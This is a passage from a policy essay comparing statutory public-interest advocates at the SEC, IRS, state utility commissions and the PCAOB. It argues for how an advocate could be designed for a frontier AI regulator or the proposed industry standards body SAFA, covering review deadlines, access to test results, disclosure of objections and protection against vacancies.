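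The study uses the presence of a state ombudsman as its instrument because states with one probably have more sympathy for consumers, but the instrument is doubtful because that sympathy could influence a utility commission directly. The data also begin in 1980, and only 17 states created their advocates in that year or later, eight of them in 1980 or 1981. That leaves very little data from before the advocates existed to compare with data from after. The model adjusts for interest rates but not separately for each year, so if allowed returns fell across the country for some other reason, the fall could be wrongly attributed to the advocates. It seems likely that advocates reduced returns somewhat, but the figure of 0.45 is much less certain.

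The result may also not hold elsewhere. Fremeth and colleagues point out that Britain has similar advocates, but that its regulator has weaker duties to give reasons and evidence and so need not consider their arguments. The utility advocates' influence may therefore depend largely on the commission's duty to address evidence and on the threat of an appeal. The SEC must also justify its rules, but its Investor Advocate can't go to court if the justification is poor. Even the utility advocates may be losing some of this advantage. Those surveyed by Katz and Schneider (2023) called working groups, public meetings and legislative hearings essential to their work, and a commission has less need to answer arguments made there.

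In 2015, Ontario passed a law requiring its energy regulator to set up a process for representing consumers. *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* contrasts this with the approach in other jurisdictions. The risk is that a regulator in charge of this process will limit criticism of itself.

Insurance has both outside advocates and a weaker kind of consumer representation. The Texas Office of Public Insurance Counsel is a separate state agency that argues for policyholders before the insurance regulator. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators draft model laws, invites consumer representatives to its meetings and helps with their travel costs. These representatives can supply facts and objections, but they have no case that the regulators must decide. Daniel Schwarcz, who helped develop the idea of regulatory contrarians, argues that consumer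 representation programmes in insurance can help limit capture, in a chapter of the 2014 book on capture that Carpenter and Moss edited. The evidence comes from case studies and gives no estimate comparable to the one for electricity.

### An office without a statute

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines the firms that audit US public companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 established the board but does not require it to have an investor advocate. The board chose to create the office under Erica Williams, who became chair in 2022, and listed it among her achievements when she left. The advocate's job was mainly to maintain and expand the board's contacts with investors, according to the PCAOB's *Senior Staff* page, so the role was more limited than its SEC counterpart.

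The planned closure that Cohn reported in August was part of a wider restructuring. The board did not need a vote of Congress for it, and an office that one chair sets up is easy for the next to remove. Money may have been one reason for the closure, since the SEC had cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, as CFO Dive reported. A change in leadership may have been another. The SEC can replace board members without cause, and Williams said that SEC Chairman Paul Atkins had asked her to resign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul*.

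The PCAOB kept its Investor Advisory Group and was still seeking new members at the end of September (Hagy, *PCAOB seeks nominations for IAG and SEIAG*, 2026). But the group is a weak substitute. In April Demetrios Logothetis, the new chairman, acknowledged complaints that the board had not always considered its advisory groups' recommendations (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis and PCAOB Board Member Botic Emphasize PCAOB Stakeholder Engagement*, 2026). The board also dropped a requirement for outside oversight of quality control at large audit firms. Auditors and the US Chamber of Commerce had objected to the requirement, while members of the investor group had insisted on keeping it (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). Some firms had reported difficulty finding qualified people for the role, so the episode doesn't prove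 industry capture.

Something similar happened at the IRS. The Taxpayer Advocacy Panel, a volunteer group that had advised the agency for more than 20 years, announced a "temporary administrative suspension" from 13 February 2026 and stopped accepting new issues from the public. The National Taxpayer Advocate, whose office the tax code requires, lost a quarter of her staff but continued to report to Congress. A statute evidently makes an advocate's office harder to abolish, but the cuts at the IRS and the vacancy at the SEC show that it does not guarantee the office enough staff, or even a head.

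### An advocate for companies

Congress created the SEC's Advocate for Small Business Capital Formation in 2016 and designed it much like the Investor Advocate. The law specifically mentions the difficulties that women-owned and minority-owned businesses have in raising money.

The two advocates will sometimes disagree. If the SEC lets more people buy shares in unlisted companies, small companies can raise money more easily, but more savers face the risks that Martin Firvida described. Congress anticipated some of this and required the small-business advocate to consult the Investor Advocate on proposed recommendations, although neither can stop the other. Small companies may well need an advocate, since they too find it hard to organise and have less money for lobbying than large ones. But when one post is vacant, the Commission hears more from the other side.

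The table compares the main designs with the SEC's Investor Advocate.

| Office | Legal basis | Access | Powers | Who appoints | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Investor Advocate | Federal statute | SEC and SRO documents, as its work requires | Recommends; reports directly to Congress | SEC Chair, after consulting the other commissioners | A few rules that cite its research |
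| National Taxpayer Advocate | Federal statute | IRS records on the cases it handles | Orders in individual cases; reports directly to Congress | Treasury Secretary | IRS agreed to 55% of one year's recommendations |
| State utility advocates | State statutes | Utilities' filings in rate reviews | Give evidence and appeal to courts | Usually the governor or attorney general | Allowed returns about 0.45 points lower, with doubts about the size |
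| PCAOB investor office | The board's own decision | No statutory right | Outreach to investors | The board | No measured effect |
| SEC small-business advocate | Federal statute | Much the same as the Investor Advocate | Recommends; reports directly to Congress | The whole Commission | No measured effect |

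## Whether an AI regulator should have a public-interest advocate

No published proposal appears to use section 915 as a model for AI regulation. Plans for new digital regulators mostly rely on the agency itself to protect the public, as Congress once relied on the SEC to protect investors. In 2023 Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill for an expert commission to regulate digital platforms in the public interest. The Belfer Center's *The Blueprint for a New Government Agency* (2023) recommended a similar body, run by several commissioners, with consumer safety as its main mission. A later plan from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, summarised in IDDP's *Bibliography Imagining a New Digital Regulator* (2026), would put platforms and AI tools under one agency and give outside researchers access to data.

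Two other proposals resemble parts of the SEC office. Tech Policy Press' *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* suggests a hotline through which state attorneys general would collect people's experiences of AI, which is part of an Ombuds's job. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, want a frontier AI body to reserve seats for public-interest organisations and protect funding for studies of privacy and other rights. But a seat does not give these organisations a staff, a right to documents or a way to report directly to Congress. The case for an advocate with all three rests on analogy with finance, tax and electricity.

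### A FINRA for frontier AI

The United States does not yet have a frontier AI regulator for an advocate to join. For much of 2026, the leading plan was to copy FINRA. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces the idea from Thomas's own April proposal to a Google policy paper in June and a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, did not make clear what the SEC would do. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also named Senator Dave McCormick as a supporter of the idea.

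The government's part in the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Li (2026), in a Chinese-language summary of the same events, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the order, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

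Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early 2027. SAFA's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and auditor accreditation. Its enforcement powers are still undecided.

Supporters of a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) argue that it could write rules faster than an agency and pay market salaries, which Thomas puts at roughly $1 million a year for a good AI engineer. They accept that capture is a danger. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy points out in *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might begin with a handful. Hoefer would therefore let a federal agency rewrite the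 body's rules, and would end any compulsory scheme after five years unless Congress renewed it.

Thomas relies more on the board. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as they do at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. However, a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, so the firms could block anyone they thought too hostile. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board's make-up is enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They would keep the industry's money away from the people who define what "safe" means.

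Critics object to the model itself. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts self-regulation only as part of a larger system, and warns against locking in an arrangement that benefits a few incumbents. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would divide the work among several specialised bodies, each under a different federal agency. An advocate would then have to follow all of them. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA works only because the SEC backs it, and that SAFA has no equivalent backing.

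### Why the Investor Advocate could not do the job

If the Bessent plan were revived and the SEC supervised an AI body, the Investor Advocate's rights over self-regulatory organizations (SROs) would probably not extend to it automatically. Securities law defines SROs as stock exchanges, registered associations of brokers such as FINRA, and clearing agencies, which settle trades. A body that tests AI models is none of these, so Congress would have to widen the definition. Under the current plan, no agency would supervise SAFA, and the Advocate would have no rights over it.

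Even with a wider definition, the Advocate could argue only for investors. In July both OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held, so few ordinary savers had a direct stake in them. Anthropic has since filed to go public, which makes the Advocate more relevant, but shareholders' interests can conflict with those of the public. If a regulator delays a model, the developer's shareholders may lose money, while a hospital patient who would suffer in a cyberattack benefits and may own no shares. A saver whose pension holds the whole stock market would also lose from a disaster, but an office that studies fees and disclosures is not equipped to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

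An advocate for the wider public would need a new statute. The argument for one rests on five claims, which get weaker as the list goes on: the regulator depends on developers for information, the public is under-represented, an insider can learn things that outsiders cannot, the advocate can stay independent, and the advocate's arguments will change decisions.

### Information and representation

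The government depends heavily on developers. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems cannot detect the risks of frontier models or assess the labs' safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies also decide who may test their models, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

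Early evidence suggests that experts think firms exploit this position. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy specialists. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and nine named information management. These are informed opinions about how capture might happen, well short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss would require.

More recent work points partly the other way. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. We would expect the reverse if firms were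 overwhelming agencies with technical material. The study found little support for the idea that firms capture regulators through comments alone.

A decision about releasing a model depends mainly on the developer's unpublished test results, which do not appear in public comments. An advocate's office would get these results from the same developers as the regulator does, so it would need the right to run or commission its own tests to offer more than a second opinion on the same facts.

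It is harder to say how badly the public is represented. On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation. Austin contrasts such private meetings with a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But elected politicians sometimes side with the public against the industry. Branch (2025) recalls in *From Principles to Policy*, testimony for the consumer group Public Citizen, that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against suspending state AI laws. The vote came despite more than $764.5 million of political spending by large technology and electronics companies in 2024 and 2025, nearly half of it from Elon Musk.

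The design of a safety test is much less visible than that vote was. Ordinary people do write to agencies about AI, but usually not in a form that helps settle technical questions. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments, 8,327 of them from individuals, because they were under two pages long and unlikely to contain much substance. An advocate with a research staff could investigate the worries that recur in such comments and give the regulator evidence about them.

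Ball (2025) raises a different problem in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others, and a central regulator would give them all one place to lobby. Lawyers, for instance, might ask for a rule requiring a licensed lawyer to check any legal document an AI system writes. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts.

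An advocate with a vague duty to "the public" would be a useful ally for these groups, because almost any profession can claim that protecting it protects its customers. This is a good reason to define the advocate's client narrowly, but a weaker reason to have no advocate, since the groups would lobby the regulator anyway. Ball also argues that technology companies have rarely sought rules that shut out competitors. That now looks less certain, because according to Li, some people in the industry fear that SAFA will shut out developers of open-source models.

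In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) goes further, arguing that because of the risk of capture, legislatures should mostly avoid AI-specific rules and rely on general laws on fraud, contracts and harm. If that is right, there is no need for an AI regulator or an advocate. But courts usually award damages only after harm has occurred, and no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

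### What an insider could add

An internal advocate could see a model's test results before release, when an outside group could not. The best objection is that the regulator could hire independent evaluators instead. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

Good evaluators would reduce the need for an advocate, but the jobs differ. An evaluator might report that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack in two of 100 attempts. Someone still has to argue that two is too many, or that the developer should fix the problem before release. Independent governors could make that argument, and unlike an advocate they could vote. But they also have to judge the case fairly, and would probably do that better after hearing from someone whose job was to argue the public's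 side.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The president now has more control over any federal regulator that such an advocate might join. *Trump v. Slaughter* arose from the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to Thomas, the Supreme Court's decision in the case means the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

It is less clear whether Congress could protect an internal advocate from dismissal, because the advocate is a subordinate. In 2020, when the Court let the president dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it left room for Congress to protect lower-ranking officials who have limited duties and make no policy. An advocate who can only recommend seems to fit that description. It is uncertain whether the exception is safe after *Slaughter*, and even a protected advocate would work for a chief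 whom the president could dismiss.

Presidential control matters here because pressure to release models quickly comes from the government as well as from companies. Austin recounts that in September Trump threatened the developers with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. An official at the FTC, which was investigating several of the same companies, said the country had to win the race to superintelligence. Although this isn't industry capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, people who want more caution lose in both cases, and an advocate whom the president's appointees can dismiss is poorly placed to help them.

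Thomas proposes to secure independence through the SRO's non-profit board, whose members the president could not remove. The board's independent governors could appoint an advocate within the SRO. The advocate would be better protected from the White House but closer to the firms, which would have helped choose the governors. Congress would have to decide whether White House influence or industry influence was the greater risk.

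### Whether anyone would listen

The claim that an advocate's arguments change decisions has the least support. A few rules cite the SEC office's research. The effect of state utility advocates is better documented, but they can usually appeal to a court. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency mentioned a public comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often answer comments to build a record that will stand up in court.

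An AI regulator could treat an advocate the same way, and might even benefit from ignoring one, because it could approve a risky model and then reassure the public that an advocate had examined it. Li quotes a person who worked with an earlier industry safety group as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes answer public concern by setting up a new organisation. A regulator would find it much harder to use an advocate this way if the public could promptly read that the advocate had objected. If Congress would not allow prompt publication of objections, it might do better not to create the office.

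### Who the client is

Section 915 gave its advocate one fairly well-defined group to represent, investors, but AI affects consumers, workers and people who never use it, and these groups often want different things.

Suppose a regulator is considering whether to delay a model by a month for more testing. The model does bookkeeping but might also help criminals attack banks. The delay would cost 50 million users $2 each, or $100 million, while bookkeepers would keep their extra work for another month. The tests would also reduce the chance of a $500 billion disaster. If they reduced it by one in 10,000, the expected benefit would be $50 million, and the users' advocate would be right to oppose the delay. At one in 1,000, the benefit would be $500 million, and an advocate for the potential victims would have a much stronger case. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well enough to tell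 these two situations apart. One person could not honestly argue for the users, the bookkeepers and the potential victims at once.

At a regulator that reviews models before release, the advocate should probably represent anyone the model could seriously harm, whether or not they use it. Consumers can refuse a product, and the FTC already works on their behalf. Workers have unions and labour agencies, though many get little help from either. Bystanders have no dealings with the developer and may not know the model exists.

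This choice could weaken public trust in the advocate. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public will not trust a body that studies only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Congress could have the advocate argue only for people at risk of serious harm, but require it to state how each recommendation would affect consumers and workers. That would at least show legislators the conflicts between these groups' interests, which they have to settle.

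### Thirty days to review a model

Under Google's proposal, developers would submit a model for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Congress could not simply copy section 915, because it gives the Commission three months to answer the Investor Advocate, and a model could be released before the answer was due.

Suppose a developer submits a model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 30. By day 12, tests show that the model can sometimes break into software that controls a power grid, and the developer offers to add a filter. The advocate asks for another week of tests to see whether users can bypass the filter. A regulator that took the full three months to reply would do so around day 103, more than ten weeks after the release.

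The regulator should have to answer within five days, and always before it approves the model. In this case the answer would be due on day 17, which leaves time for the extra week of tests. If the regulator did not answer, approval would wait for up to ten days. After that, only the head of the regulator could approve the model, with signed reasons. The advocate would not have a veto, because the regulator could end the wait with a one-page refusal. The idea comes from the Taxpayer Advocate's orders, which only a very senior official can cancel.

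Developers would reasonably want protection from last-minute objections, so the advocate should have to file by day 20 unless new evidence appears. While the scheme remained voluntary, the regulator could withhold its approval but not stop the release.

**Secret material.** Fleming waited nine months for a staff analysis, longer than nine of these reviews would take in a row. An AI statute should therefore list what the advocate receives on day 0, including the test results, the developer's safety assessment and access to the model. This requirement should apply to private testing bodies as well as the regulator. The advocate and a few staff would need security clearances before the first review, since getting them can take months.

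**Public reporting.** Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for test findings: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details. The advocate's objections could be disclosed the same way. Two reports a year would be too slow, so the public would learn within a week of the regulator's decision that the advocate had objected, roughly why, and how the regulator had replied. The regulator and the developer would see the full argument, and cleared members of Congress would get any classified part.

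Someone would have to check the public version for secrets, which conflicts with section 915's ban on prior review. An official outside the regulator could be given two days to do this and allowed to remove only classified or dangerous details.

**Vacancies.** The SEC post has been empty for most of 2026, a period in which an AI regulator might review dozens of models. The statute should require the advocate to name a deputy in advance, who would take over with full powers as soon as the post became vacant and serve until a successor arrived. The appointing official would then gain nothing by delaying the appointment. Congress could also give the advocate a fixed term and require 30 days' notice to Congress, with reasons, before any dismissal. The law already requires such notice for inspectors general, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving it. The deputy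 is the more dependable safeguard because the office could keep objecting after the advocate left.
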